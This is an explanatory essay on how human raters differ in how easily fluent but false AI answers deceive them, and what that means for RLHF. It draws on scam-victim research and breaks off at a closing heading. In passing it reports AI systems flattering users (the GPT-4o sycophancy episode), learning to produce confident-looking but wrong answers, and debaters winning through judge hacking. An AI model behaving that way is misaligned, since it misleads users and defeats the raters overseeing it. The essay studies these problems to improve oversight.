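# Whose judgment should count when human raters differ in how easily they are deceived

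## How people's verdicts train and check AI systems, and what it means for a rater to be deceived

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems rely on raters, people who judge which of a system's answers are good and whose verdicts help to train or check it. Some raters are paid, and others are ordinary users who press a button under a reply. They differ in how easily a fluent but false answer deceives them. This difference affects more than the raters, because developers use their verdicts to train systems that millions of people use.

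Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether boiling tap water removes lead. It doesn't, because the lead stays in the pot while some of the water evaporates. The chatbot produces two replies. Reply A is a confident yes, with numbered steps and a reference to unnamed health authorities. Reply B is a two-sentence answer that boiling does not help but a filter certified for lead does. Two raters, Ana and Ben, compare the replies. Ana finds A clear and authoritative and picks it, while Ben picks B. Neither looks up the chemistry, and both verdicts enter the training data with equal weight.

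### From verdict to training

Feedback training means training a model to produce what raters or users approve of. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. Second, they collect human verdicts on its outputs and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers raters will prefer. Third, the language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

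The verdicts are usually choices between two answers to the same prompt. To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the model gives the probability that a rater prefers A as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Training adjusts the scores to best fit the observed choices. If Ana's and Ben's choices are the only evidence, each answer is chosen half the time, and the formula gives one half only when r(A) equals r(B). The reward model therefore learns to give advice that leaves lead in the water the same score as advice that removes it.

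A reward model learns from many comparisons on unrelated questions, and it picks up whatever the preferred answers have in common. If raters often side with Ana, numbered steps and appeals to authority can earn a higher score on questions that no rater saw. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes this as rewarding behaviour that "looks good" without being good, and lists time pressure as one cause of the errors that developers train into their systems.

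Lambert now treats RLHF as only one component of the training that follows pretraining, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as whether code runs. Deceived raters can therefore do harm on fewer tasks, but they can still do it in the large part of a chatbot's work that nobody can test automatically, which includes advice, explanation, summaries and judgments of tone.

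### Who gives the verdicts

Paid raters remain part of the process. The system card that Anthropic (2026) published with its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models reports that workers on outside platforms do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Mercor, which supplies such workers, says about 30,000 professionals are active on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature about this work. The feature follows a former content marketer under the pseudonym Katya. On one project, she and several hundred others wrote sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for judging answers. On another, she graded real chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. That job began on a Sunday evening with 45 minutes' notice, and she worked until she had to sleep. A mistake in the written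 criteria can matter more than a mistaken verdict on one comparison, because it can affect every answer later graded by those criteria.

Ordinary users also rate AI systems, mostly without thinking of it as rating. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in an April 2025 update to GPT‑4o. Together with other changes, the new signal probably helped make the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI followed the users' judgment and released the update, then began withdrawing it within days.

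AI raters are the remaining source of verdicts. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) defines reinforcement learning from AI feedback as a method in which one model judges another's outputs by a "constitution", a set of principles that people have written. This is cheaper than using human raters and can be used on harder tasks, and it works even when developers build both models from the same starting point. But people still choose the principles, and the judging model may have learned from human verdicts.

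The large developers combine these sources. Anthropic's notice on how it trains its models lists human reviewers who evaluate several responses to a prompt, feedback that users submit, and its constitution-based method. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) includes human-preference data and user chats among the training material for the Gemini 3 Pro family. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is vaguer about ratings. It mentions interactions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, data from vendors and experienced professionals, and synthetic data from OpenAI's own models. Neither Google nor OpenAI discloses how much of the training signal comes from each source, so outsiders cannot tell how much a given model depends on people like Ana.

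### Debate and consultancy

Some answers are too long or too technical for a rater to check alone. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is one way to address this. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and attack each other's claims, then a human judge picks the winner, which is rewarded in training. The hope is that a judge can recognise a flaw once an opponent points it out, even if the judge would never have found it alone. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the general aim of such methods as reducing harder problems to easier ones on which human judgment is reliable. The result still depends on the judge's verdict, and a debater may also win by exploiting the judge's errors, a failure known as judge hacking. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that current oversight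 protocols assume a single human can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, but that experts will probably still disagree about some subtasks of hard research questions.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single AI adviser argue for an answer the experimenters have assigned to it. The assigned answer is right in some cases and wrong in others. The judge may question the adviser before deciding whether to believe it, but has to find any flaw in the argument without an opponent's help. If judges decide more accurately after debates than after consultations, the opponent is the likely reason. Consultancy is also closer to how most people use chatbots, since they consult one system and make up their own minds.

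### What counts as being deceived

An answer deceives a rater when it is wrong and something in it that makes it look right leads the rater to believe it is right. Reply A deceived Ana if its numbered steps and its mention of health authorities persuaded her.

The definition leaves out intent, which ordinary usage normally includes. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found the same dispute over manipulation, where some definitions require intention and others avoid the matter. It reports no consensus on how to establish intent in an AI system. Feedback training rewards a misleading answer whether or not anything in the model planned to mislead. Without intent, the definition also covers a model's honest mistakes when it states them with unearned confidence, but anyone can test for deception without looking inside the model. A tester can strip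 reply A down to its bare claim, show that to comparable raters, and measure the presentation's effect by any drop in acceptance.

This test helps distinguish deception from carelessness and fatigue, which people often confuse with it. A careless rater clicks the wrong button, or picks the reply on the left without reading it. Rewriting the answer would not change her choice, because its content played no part in it. Fatigue is a mixed case, because a rater too tired to check an answer may judge it by how it looks, and then she is deceived as well as tired.

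Honest disagreement about values involves no false belief. If Ana wants a chatbot to be gentle with a grieving user and Ben wants it to be frank, they can agree on every fact and still choose differently.

Lack of expertise is harder to separate from deception. A rater who knows that she knows no chemistry can decline to answer or guess at random without being deceived. She becomes easier to deceive when she relies on other cues to judge the answer. UK AISI notes that non-experts can judge the trustworthiness of an expert's message from its tone, confidence or crispness. Those cues carry some information when they come from a human specialist with a reputation to lose, but a model trained on approval can learn to produce them whether its answer is right or wrong.

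*AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 paper from the institute and its academic partners (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues), draws similar distinctions. It argues that making AI systems behave as people want is largely a problem about the people who supervise them, and names five bottlenecks: people's judgment is biased and shifts with the context, their values differ and conflict, they can attend to only so much material, they have trouble reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and they cannot verify work beyond their expertise. Deception is not listed separately. It fits best under biased judgment, although tiredness and ignorance both make it easier. More time helps a careless rater and a specialist can replace an ignorant one, but neither resolves a disagreement about values. Unfortunately, the training data records the same thing in every case, that the rater preferred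 A.

Suppose a rater likes flattery but recognises it. A chatbot calls his middling business plan brilliant. He does not believe the praise, but he enjoys it and presses thumbs up. By the definition, the reply has not deceived him, because he holds no false belief about the plan. Carroll and colleagues use the term covertness for the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. The flattery is not covert in this sense either, because he knows what the chatbot is doing. If thumbs up means that he liked the reply, his verdict is also accurate.

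The rater may recognise the flattery and still come away thinking slightly better of the plan than he would have otherwise. One could check by comparing his estimate of the plan's chances with those of similar people who had received a sober reply. His thumbs-up also rewards flattery in general, so the model will flatter other users who believe it. A rater can therefore help to train a deceptive system without being deceived himself, and a developer who protected raters perfectly from false beliefs would still have this problem.

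### Discrimination, suspicion and the false positive rate

Calling one rater "harder to fool" than another can mean two things. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suspicion is a readiness to say "false", which catches more bad answers but also rejects more good ones. Either can lower the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that a rater accepts as right. The same distinction matters in research on what predicts whether a person will fall for a scam, because someone who hangs up on every caller avoids scammers but also misses real calls from their bank.

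The table below gives invented figures for four raters who each judge 100 right and 100 wrong answers. Suspicion is the share of all answers that a rater rejects. Discrimination is the percentage of right answers the rater accepts minus the percentage of wrong answers the rater accepts.

| Rater | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (false positive rate) | Suspicion | Discrimination | Correct verdicts out of 200 |
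|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 90 | 20 (20%) | 45% | 70 points | 170 |
| Trusting | 95 | 60 (60%) | 22.5% | 35 points | 135 |
| Suspicious | 40 | 5 (5%) | 77.5% | 35 points | 135 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 (0%) | 100% | 0 points | 100 |

The trusting and the suspicious rater are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. They make the same number of mistakes, but the trusting rater accepts more wrong answers and rejects fewer right ones. The suspicious rater would look better than the discerning one if we counted only false positives, even though the discerning rater judges 35 more answers correctly.

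A rater who rejects every answer is never deceived into accepting a bad one, but her ratings are useless for training. She gives every answer the same mark, so a reward model can't learn from her which answers are better. The same is true of a rater who accepts everything. Suspicion matters less when raters must choose between two answers, as Ana and Ben did, because they can't reject both. It matters more with thumbs-up buttons, in consultancy, and whenever a person has to approve or block a single output.

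### The problem as UK AISI states it

UK AISI's agenda treats this as a problem in mechanism design, a field of economics that studies rules for leading people with limited knowledge and their own motives to a good collective result. It assumes that a model produces text, code or actions whose quality is knowable in theory, even if nobody can see it immediately. One or more human raters express preferences about these outputs and may also state how confident they are. Other AI systems may assist the raters, but the model being trained knows more about the task than either the raters or their assistants. The raters' judgments then shape the model, and the aim is to design this process so that the outputs are in fact good.

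The agenda's main concern is systematic error, which leans in one direction and so does not average out as the data grows. The sources it lists are idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots. A separate workshop paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, adds some well-studied examples: an irrelevant extra option can shift people's preference between two others, an anchor can skew a numerical estimate, and people stop searching at the first option that seems good enough. Researchers have rarely applied that literature to judgments of open-ended text, so the size of these effects on chatbot ratings is mostly a guess.

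Because the agenda assumes a knowable truth, it makes sense to call a rater mistaken, and disputes purely about values need some other treatment. The assumption that the model knows more than the rater is more troubling. Ben caught the error about lead because he happened to know about lead. On a question about tax law or protein chemistry, he may have to judge the answer only by how it looks, as Ana did.

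## Who is deceived by scams, and in what circumstances

Ana accepted a wrong answer because it looked authoritative and she had no quick way to check it. Scammers depend on people doing the same, so fraud research can help show who falls for a convincing falsehood, though the evidence is limited. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* (2026), a review by Yaniv Hanoch and colleagues, describes psychological research on susceptibility as just emerging. An earlier review, *The Scams Among Us* (2021), found mixed results for age and for personality traits such as risk taking. This is partly because studies that seem to count the same victims often count people at different points in a scam.

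### What a scam study counts

Researchers use "exposure" to mean that a scam reaches a person. Engagement means that she responds, for instance by answering the phone or clicking a link. Compliance means that she does what the scammer wants, usually by paying or giving away personal information. Reporting means that she later tells someone. Susceptibility is the chance that she accepts the deception once it has reached her. A survey that asks people whether they lost money to fraud measures a mixture of exposure, susceptibility and willingness to report.

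Counts of fraud victims can mislead because they mix how often people encounter fraud with how often they lose money once they do. In the consumer survey behind *Integrating Individual Factors to Construct Recognition Models of Consumer Fraud Victimization*, 58.6% of some 36,000 participants said they had encountered fraud, and 6.05% of those had lost money. Younger people were more likely to have encountered fraud, but among people who had, those who lost money were older on average than those who didn't. Age explained only about 1% of the variation in exposure and 0.2% of the variation in losses after exposure, so it would be little help in predicting either for a given person.

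Researchers can avoid this problem by running the scam themselves. *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) describes a mock scam tested on 644 people from a long-running study of ageing in Chicago, whose average age was 85.6. Without warning the participants, the researchers sent them letters and emails from a fictitious "US Retirement Protection Task Force" about a possible breach of their account. A live agent also tried to phone each of them twice. Of the 644, 441 (68.5%) neither answered nor called the number in the letter. Another 97 (15.1%) spoke to the agent but were sceptical and gave no information. The researchers classed the remaining 106 (16.4%) as "converted".

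Conversion is broader than compliance because it includes people who talked to the agent without showing scepticism and people who confirmed that they had not changed their account details. About 12% of all participants shared personal information, and close to 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number, which are better estimates of how many people a criminal could have exploited. These figures may still be too low, since the agent applied no pressure and the agency did not exist. Yu and colleagues expect that a fraudster impersonating a real agency would have been more successful.

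Unanswered calls are harder to interpret, because some people may have been wary of unknown numbers and others may have been out. The figures for participants with dementia, recalculated here from the published counts, show how much this uncertainty matters.

| | With dementia (82 people) | Without dementia (562 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Answered or called in | 19 (23%) | 184 (33%) |
| Converted, as a share of those who answered or called in | 15 (79%) | 91 (49%) |
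| Converted, as a share of the whole group | 15 (18%) | 91 (16%) |

Dementia seems to make almost no difference across the whole sample but a large one among people who spoke to the agent. People with dementia were less likely to come to the phone, which hid most of their greater susceptibility. Nineteen people are too few for a precise estimate, but the same thing can happen with any trait that affects both how often scams reach people and how they respond.

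The experiment also included no honest caller, so it cannot show whether the sceptics could tell a scam from an honest call or were suspicious of everyone. Nearly every study that counts victims has the same limitation.

Underreporting further distorts the data on who is deceived. Victims don't report close to 90% of frauds, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms*, which summarises the Hanoch review. Even a confidential questionnaire may miss many victims. For *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) wrote to households whose payments to mail scammers US postal inspectors had intercepted. Over a third of the 823 respondents aged 60 or over reported no fraud in the past year.

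A third of the victims did not report what had happened. Shame and poor memory probably account for some of the missing reports, though nobody can say how many. Others may be missing because the researchers had addresses without names, and another member of the household filled in the form. The questionnaire also covered only the previous 12 months, while inspectors had intercepted some of the payments up to two years earlier. The inspectors returned the money, and a person who got her cheque back may not think of herself as having paid.

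Questionnaires about financial exploitation do not agree well with each other. Yang, Hackett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological, social, and health-related factors predict risk for financial exploitation*, surveyed 1,918 Americans in three studies. In the third, they used two scales. One lists 30 experiences from the past year, such as someone taking money for work and never doing it. The other covers the circumstances in which people make financial decisions, including how anxious or confident they feel. The researchers expected a strong correlation but found one of 0.33, so the scales shared about 11% of their variation. When they sorted people into no, low and high risk, only 420 of 933 fell into the same category on both scales.

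### Why surveys and scammers' records disagree about age

In a national survey by Yang and colleagues, adults under 50 reported more exploitation than older adults, by about 0.8 of a standard deviation, although most people assume that the old are the easiest to deceive. Younger people scored higher on every item of both scales. This could mean that they are more susceptible, but they also spend more time online, where they may meet more scammers. The researchers who developed the scales also had older people in mind. One item is whether someone has borrowed money without paying it back, which is common at 25 and often involves no deception.

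Scammers' own records include victims who never report the fraud. *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024) merged databases covering 1.33 million Americans who had paid mail scammers over 20 years. Victims in their 70s and 80s were 9% more likely than victims in their 50s to pay again, and victims aged 18 to 29 were 24% less likely. DeLiema, Langton and colleagues (2023), in *Aging and mass marketing fraud*, had reported the same percentages from nearly a million of these victims, after controlling for how often each person had already paid. They compared this result with official complaints, in which older adults report fraud less often but lose more money, and repeat payments could explain both patterns.

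The surveys and the records measure different things, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Everyone in the records had paid at least once, so the records can show who pays again but not who is likely to pay in the first place. They also cover only scams by post, which may suit older people's habits, and the scammers kept track of who had paid and could write to those people again. The 9% difference is also modest. When DeLiema and Gao's team surveyed households known to have paid, respondents in their 70s and 80s reported about as many incidents as those in their 60s.

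Experiments can give young and old the same exposure to deception, but their results conflict on whether older people are easier to deceive. *Spot the Scam* (2026) cites studies in which older age increased susceptibility and others in which young and old detected scams equally well. In *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation*, participants judged emotional pleas, some of them from murderers who were lying, and could donate money. Older adults showed more truth bias, a tendency to believe what people say, and participants with more truth bias gave more to the liars. But age was not directly related to the amount given, and young and old both gave the murderers about $31 on average. The researchers suggest that another factor, perhaps older people's social support or younger people's poor financial knowledge, offset the difference in truth bias.

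*Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age* describes an experiment in which people received simulated phishing emails while believing they were in a study of how well they "understand themselves and others". It reports that older age combined with lower cognition and with a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease to increase vulnerability. This suggests that age matters partly as a stand-in for changes that only some old people undergo.

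### Education and financial knowledge

Schooling offers little protection. In the Chicago experiment, the people who converted averaged 16.4 years of education and the sceptics 15.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. DeLiema and Gao's team found no relationship between education and the number of frauds that known victims reported. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) followed 304 Americans for four years and found no relationship either. It also cites earlier work in which more educated people were later defrauded more often.

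Yang and colleagues found some evidence the other way. They combined education and income into a measure of socioeconomic status, and people with lower status scored as more vulnerable on one of their two exploitation scales. The other scale showed no such relationship in any of the three studies. Because the measure includes income, the result might reflect money worries more than schooling.

Financial literacy predicts who is deceived somewhat better. The Chicago sceptics answered 80% of the financial literacy questions correctly and the converts 73%. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen sceptic would outscore a random convert about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if literacy made no difference. But the gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out people with dementia, whereas the difference in scam awareness, a separate measure on which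 the converts did worst, remained significant.

Knowing about fraud may help people only if they know about certain kinds. *Capturing Adults' Familiarity With Financial Fraud* (2026) asked people to list every type of fraud they could think of. People who mentioned threat-based scams were less likely to have lost money, but those who mentioned identity theft or consumer scams were more likely to have been targeted, possibly because being targeted was how they learned about these frauds.

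One reason educated, financially competent people do no better may be that they attract more scams. In the consumer survey, people who had encountered fraud had more assets, income and debt than people who hadn't, but among those who had encountered it, financial status made no difference to who lost money. Education may also help victims realise that they have been cheated, so more educated people would report it.

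A knowledgeable person may be deceived because her knowledge is about something else. Understanding compound interest and bond prices prepares her well to evaluate an honestly presented investment, but it doesn't help her judge whether the man on the phone works for the government. Even someone who could have seen through a scam still has to stop and think about it, which scammers try hard to prevent.

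### Cognitive decline, and what an f-squared of 0.03 means

Poorer thinking and memory are among the more consistent predictors of being deceived by scams. Yang and colleagues asked people to compare their everyday abilities, such as remembering where they had put things, with what they could do ten years earlier. People who reported more decline also reported more exploitation. In the first study, of 680 people aged 50 or over around Philadelphia, this relationship had an f-squared of 0.030.

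To calculate f-squared, researchers fit one statistical model with the predictor and one without it. R², the share of the variation in exploitation scores that a model accounts for, is then compared between the two:

f² = (R² with the predictor − R² without it) / (1 − R² with the predictor).

A value of 0.03 means that self-rated decline accounts for about 2.9% of the variation that the other factors leave unexplained (0.03 divided by 1.03), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17. If we picked two people who were alike on the other factors and guessed that the one reporting more decline had suffered more exploitation, we would be right about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. This assumes bell-shaped scores. By the usual convention, 0.02 is a small effect and 0.15 is a medium one.

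The third study gave a larger estimate, 0.087, which would raise the guess to about 59 in 100. An effect of either size could matter to a public health agency, because a slight increase in risk across millions of people produces many victims, but it is of little use for judging whether a particular person is easy to deceive. The estimates may also be somewhat inflated, because people reported both their own decline and their own exploitation, and someone in low spirits may describe both as worse than they were.

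Greater cognitive decline does not always make people more vulnerable to scams. *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability* reports interviews with 50 older adults with cognitive decline, in which those who retained better general cognition scored as more vulnerable. One possible reason, suggested by the Chicago results, is that a person must be able to answer the phone and follow a scammer's story before acting on it. The impairments that prevent the most impaired people from managing their own affairs may therefore also protect them from strangers.

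People may also be susceptible to scams before they show any obvious impairment. In *Financial Exploitation Vulnerability in Older Age*, Han (2024) scanned the brains of 97 older adults without significant cognitive impairment. Those who felt more financially vulnerable tended to have a thinner entorhinal cortex, the first brain region to deteriorate in Alzheimer's disease. Serious risk may require more than one weakness. *Cognitive Impairment as a Vulnerability for Exploitation*, a review, describes a study of 200 older people in which the risk rose most when poor financial decision-making and possible cognitive decline occurred together.

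### Reflection, impulsiveness and overconfidence

These traits are more relevant to working-age adults, but the evidence on them is patchier. Researchers often measure analytic reasoning with the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. One version asks how many cubic feet of dirt there are in a hole three feet long, three feet wide and three feet deep. The answer is zero, because a hole contains no dirt, but many people multiply and say 27.

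People who stop to question the obvious answer seem likely to question scams too. Helen Jones and colleagues reported in 2019 that people with lower scores on a test of this tendency made more mistakes when judging whether emails were legitimate, though the relationship was modest. Yang and colleagues included the test in their national survey and predicted that scores would be related to exploitation, but they don't list it among the significant associations they report. The two results are compatible, because people asked to sort emails in an experiment are explicitly prompted to reflect, while people who receive a scam during a working day are not.

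The evidence on impulsiveness is also mixed. The Chicago researchers measured how strongly people preferred a smaller sum now to a larger one later, and how averse they were to risk. Neither measure differed significantly among the people who converted, the sceptics and those who never answered. But among known victims of mail fraud, DeLiema and colleagues found that people more willing to take financial risks reported more incidents, as did people who played the lottery. Those who had recently bought both draw tickets and scratch cards reported 50% more incidents than those who had bought neither.

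A taste for gambling could weaken a person's judgment of prize offers, and it could also expose her to more scams. People who enter sweepstakes give their addresses to strangers, and people who stay on the line with telemarketers hear more pitches, some of them fraudulent. The survey found more fraud victims among people with these habits, but we cannot tell from it whether they would be any worse at judging a given offer.

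Keith Gamble and colleagues, using earlier data from the same Chicago cohort, reported in a 2014 working paper that overconfidence about financial knowledge was a risk factor for falling victim to fraud. This helps to explain why knowledge protects so weakly. A person who has learned a little about investing may become more confident than her knowledge justifies, and then see less reason to ask for a second opinion.

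Leguizamon and colleagues measured perceived financial vulnerability with a six-item scale and found that people who saw themselves as more vulnerable were more likely to report fraud later. This is evidence against the idea that victims are simply the people who think it could never happen to them. It doesn't refute the overconfidence finding, because overconfidence is a gap between confidence and knowledge, and someone can have little confidence in her financial judgment but still more than her knowledge justifies.

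### Loneliness, and whether company helps

Lonely people report more fraud. In DeLiema and colleagues' survey of known victims, each additional point on a three-point loneliness scale was associated with 46% more incidents. Yang and colleagues found that people with less social support, or a stronger need to belong, reported more exploitation, although these effects were smaller than the one for cognitive decline.

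DeLiema and colleagues found no support for their prediction that company would protect people from scams, for example because a spouse or friend could point out that a prize is fake. Victims who lived with others reported as many frauds as victims who lived alone, and frequent contact with friends and family made no significant difference. People who regularly asked those they trusted for financial advice did no better, and among respondents who had answered every question, advice-seekers reported 14% more incidents.

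Some of the causation may run the other way, because people who have just lost money have a good reason to ask for advice. But advice could also fail. Scammers often tell their targets to keep the matter secret, so a friend who could have warned them hears about it too late or not at all. The friend may also make the same mistake as the victim, and in some frauds it is the friend who passes on the offer, having already fallen for it.

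The quality of relationships may matter more than their number. Han found that, among 115 older adults without significant cognitive impairment, financial vulnerability was related to the depth of their relationships but not the breadth. This would explain why loneliness predicts fraud better than living alone does, since a person can share a house with someone she would never tell about a new online boyfriend.

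In the Chicago experiment, converts and sceptics had nearly identical loneliness scores. This may be because a caller who warns of a breached account doesn't offer companionship, which is the main thing a romance scammer offers. DeLiema and colleagues argue that scams appeal to people whose unmet needs they promise to satisfy. They found a similar pattern with money, as people who could not have raised $2,000 in an emergency reported 30% more incidents than people who could. If they are right, the same woman might hang up on a fake tax official but send money to a man she has never met, and the generally gullible person whom many researchers are trying to identify may not exist.

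### Pressure, distraction and authority

Scammers can't change the victim characteristics discussed so far, but they can choose the moment and shape the conversation. AARP, the American organisation for older people, describes a general manager at Lifelock, a company that sells protection against identity theft. On a busy day he received a text message from "Natalie", the chief financial officer, saying she was about to join a call and needed his help. He was somewhat suspicious, but his professional knowledge didn't stop him from replying. It did protect him when she asked him to buy gift cards for clients, because he remembered that the company didn't do that and ended the conversation.

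Psychologists often explain such cases with the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. Elaboration means thinking about the content of a message by comparing it with what one knows, looking for objections, and working out what would follow if it were true. According to the model, people do this only when they have the motivation and the ability. They then follow what Petty and Cacioppo called the central route, where whether the message persuades them depends largely on the quality of its arguments. When motivation or ability is low, they take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as the speaker's status or the number of arguments. Most real judgments fall between the two.

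In a 1981 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman had students listen to a proposal for a compulsory final examination. The proposal contained either strong or weak arguments and came from either an expert source or a high-school class. The strength of the arguments influenced the students' opinions most when they believed the exam would start the following year and affect them personally, while the source influenced them most when they believed the exam was ten years away.

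The model predicts that if distraction prevents people from evaluating arguments, it should make weak arguments more persuasive and strong arguments less so. Petty and colleagues had found this in 1976. Distraction therefore makes people worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones, not simply more willing to say yes. A distracted person may wrongly dismiss a real warning from her bank as well as believe a false one.

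Most of scammers' methods fit the model. A deadline leaves less time to think, and in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people asked to respond quickly misjudged more emails. A caller who keeps talking takes up the target's attention. An official title gives the target a cue to rely on instead of an argument. *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, a systematic review, lists official-looking claims and urgent or scarce opportunities among the common features of online fraud, and reports that official logos and names make older adults more trusting.

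In the Chicago experiment, which tested a scam that claimed the authority of an invented agency, about half of the people who answered the phone converted. Of the 17 who called the number in the letter themselves, 12 converted. The experiment had no comparison group whose caller claimed no authority, so the effect of the invented agency can't be separated from that of ordinary politeness.

The model works less well for long frauds. Someone who spends months on a fake investment may study the charts and check her balance each night. She is elaborating a great deal, but the scammer has fabricated the evidence, including her account statements, so careful reasoning leads her to a false conclusion. The division into central and peripheral cues can also be made to fit many results after the fact, because the same official letterhead can be a superficial cue to one person and relevant evidence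 to another.

### What strong emotion changes

Emotion may work differently from distraction. *Victimization mechanisms and countermeasures in telecom network fraud* describes the affect heuristic, a tendency to judge risks and benefits by how one feels about them. People tend to see more benefit and less risk in something that feels attractive. A romance scammer's compliments would then make his later request for money seem safer, even if he offered no argument for it.

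To test the effect of emotion, researchers at Stanford put older and younger adults into a state of excitement, anger or relative calm, then showed them misleading advertisements and asked how much they wanted to buy the products. In their analysis, published in 2018, both excitement and anger increased people's intention to buy. The intensity of the emotion seems to have mattered more than whether it was pleasant or unpleasant.

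An earlier account, Stanford News' *Financial fraud targeting older adults often involves appeals to emotions*, reported the effect in older adults only. In the published analysis, the effect did not differ significantly between the age groups. Both can be true, because an effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in another without differing reliably between them. Older adults did report a greater intention to buy than younger adults, regardless of their emotional state.

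In the study described earlier, the excited and angry older adults wanted the advertised products more than the calm ones did, but they did not find the advertisements more credible. Under the previous section's definition of deception, which requires a false belief, emotion made them more willing to act on the claims without making them more deceived. A study that only counts payments to scammers cannot show whether people were more deceived or just more willing to act, because either can lead them to pay.

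The experiment has weaknesses as evidence about fraud. Participants spent no money, and saying they would like to buy a product is very different from wiring savings abroad. The effect also appeared in participants who became emotional as intended, and was weaker in the rest. That makes sense if emotion is the cause, but participants were not randomly assigned to these two groups. People who are easily excited or angered in a laboratory may differ from calmer people in other ways that affect what they buy.

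Handling emotions well may offer some protection against scams. In *Older and wiser*, a study of susceptibility to investment fraud in 281 people aged 18 to 82, Mueller, Wood and colleagues report that emotional intelligence was protective. Yang and colleagues found that people who tended to make themselves feel worse, for example by dwelling on their problems, reported more exploitation, especially if they had low socioeconomic status. It is therefore hard in practice to separate a momentary emotion from a lasting way of dealing with emotions.

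### Susceptibility as a trait and as a state

A trait is a characteristic that stays with a person, such as a general readiness to trust strangers. A state comes and goes, like tiredness or panic. We can write a person's susceptibility at a given moment as

susceptibility = the person's usual level + the deviation at that moment.

If people differ widely in how easily they are usually deceived, and each person varies little from one occasion to another, the same people will fall for scams repeatedly. If most people are usually about equally easy to deceive but each varies a lot, almost anyone can become a victim when they are more susceptible than usual, and knowing who was scammed last year will be of little help in predicting who will be scammed next year.

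The scammers' records seem at first to support the trait view strongly, because some victims responded so often that it is hard to explain by temporary circumstances. DeLiema and Langton (2021) found in *Older Victims of Mass Marketing Scams* that the 10,000 most frequent victims had each responded between 82 and 562 times. When postal inspectors drew up their first list of households for the DeLiema and Gao survey, the 16,903 usable entries covered only 2,857 addresses, or nearly six payments per household in 17 months.

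Some lasting cause must explain why these households keep being deceived, but it need not be a trait of character. Scammers have every reason to keep writing to a household they know has paid, so its exposure grows with each payment. Poverty, isolation and illness can also last for years. The most frequent victims are an extreme group, and they may have a stable weakness that most people who are deceived once do not share.

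Leguizamon and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they measured vulnerability before the fraud took place. They compared 304 people's 2018 scores on the perceived vulnerability scale with the frauds these people reported in 2022, excluding anyone whose fraud dated from before 2018. Each additional point on the scale, which runs from 6 to 18, multiplied the odds of later fraud by 1.62. A randomly chosen later victim would have a higher score than a randomly chosen non-victim about 70% of the time.

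So vulnerability persists to some degree over four years, but the score only weakly predicts which individuals will be defrauded. Of the 96 people in the highest-scoring group, 12 later reported fraud, so a developer who screened out raters with a score like this would mostly exclude people who were never defrauded. The other seven of the 19 victims came from the lower-scoring groups. With so few cases, the real figures could be noticeably better or worse. The scale covers a person's finances as well as her psychology, and both can stay the same for years.

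The evidence that temporary states affect how easily people are deceived comes from stronger methods but less realistic situations. The Stanford team changed people's emotions, Jones and colleagues changed how much time people had, and susceptibility changed in both experiments. Because the researchers decided who was excited or hurried, differences in character are a less likely explanation than they are in a survey. But the experiments involved no real losses, and they didn't measure how often people are in these states when real scams reach them.

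The Association for Psychological Science reports that Jacob Stanley and David Smith, who wrote a commentary accompanying the Hanoch review, want researchers to move beyond "static profiles" of people at risk and study how people, environments and technologies combine to create "exploitable moments". The DeLiema and Gao survey supports their criticism of profiles, since all its predictors together explained only 23% of the variation in how often known victims reported fraud. But the other 77% includes memory errors, differences in exposure and unmeasured traits, so it can't all be attributed to temporary states.

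Researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly, with comparable scams, on good days and bad ones, to learn how much being deceived depends on the person and how much on the circumstances. The surveys mostly measured each person once, and the Chicago team combined its calls into a single result for each participant. The evidence so far suggests that some people are lastingly easier to deceive than others, and that this difference is modest except in a small group of repeat victims, for whom it is large. It also suggests that circumstances affect people of all ages, but the size of that effect outside the laboratory is unknown.

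## Whether susceptibility to scams carries over to rating AI answers

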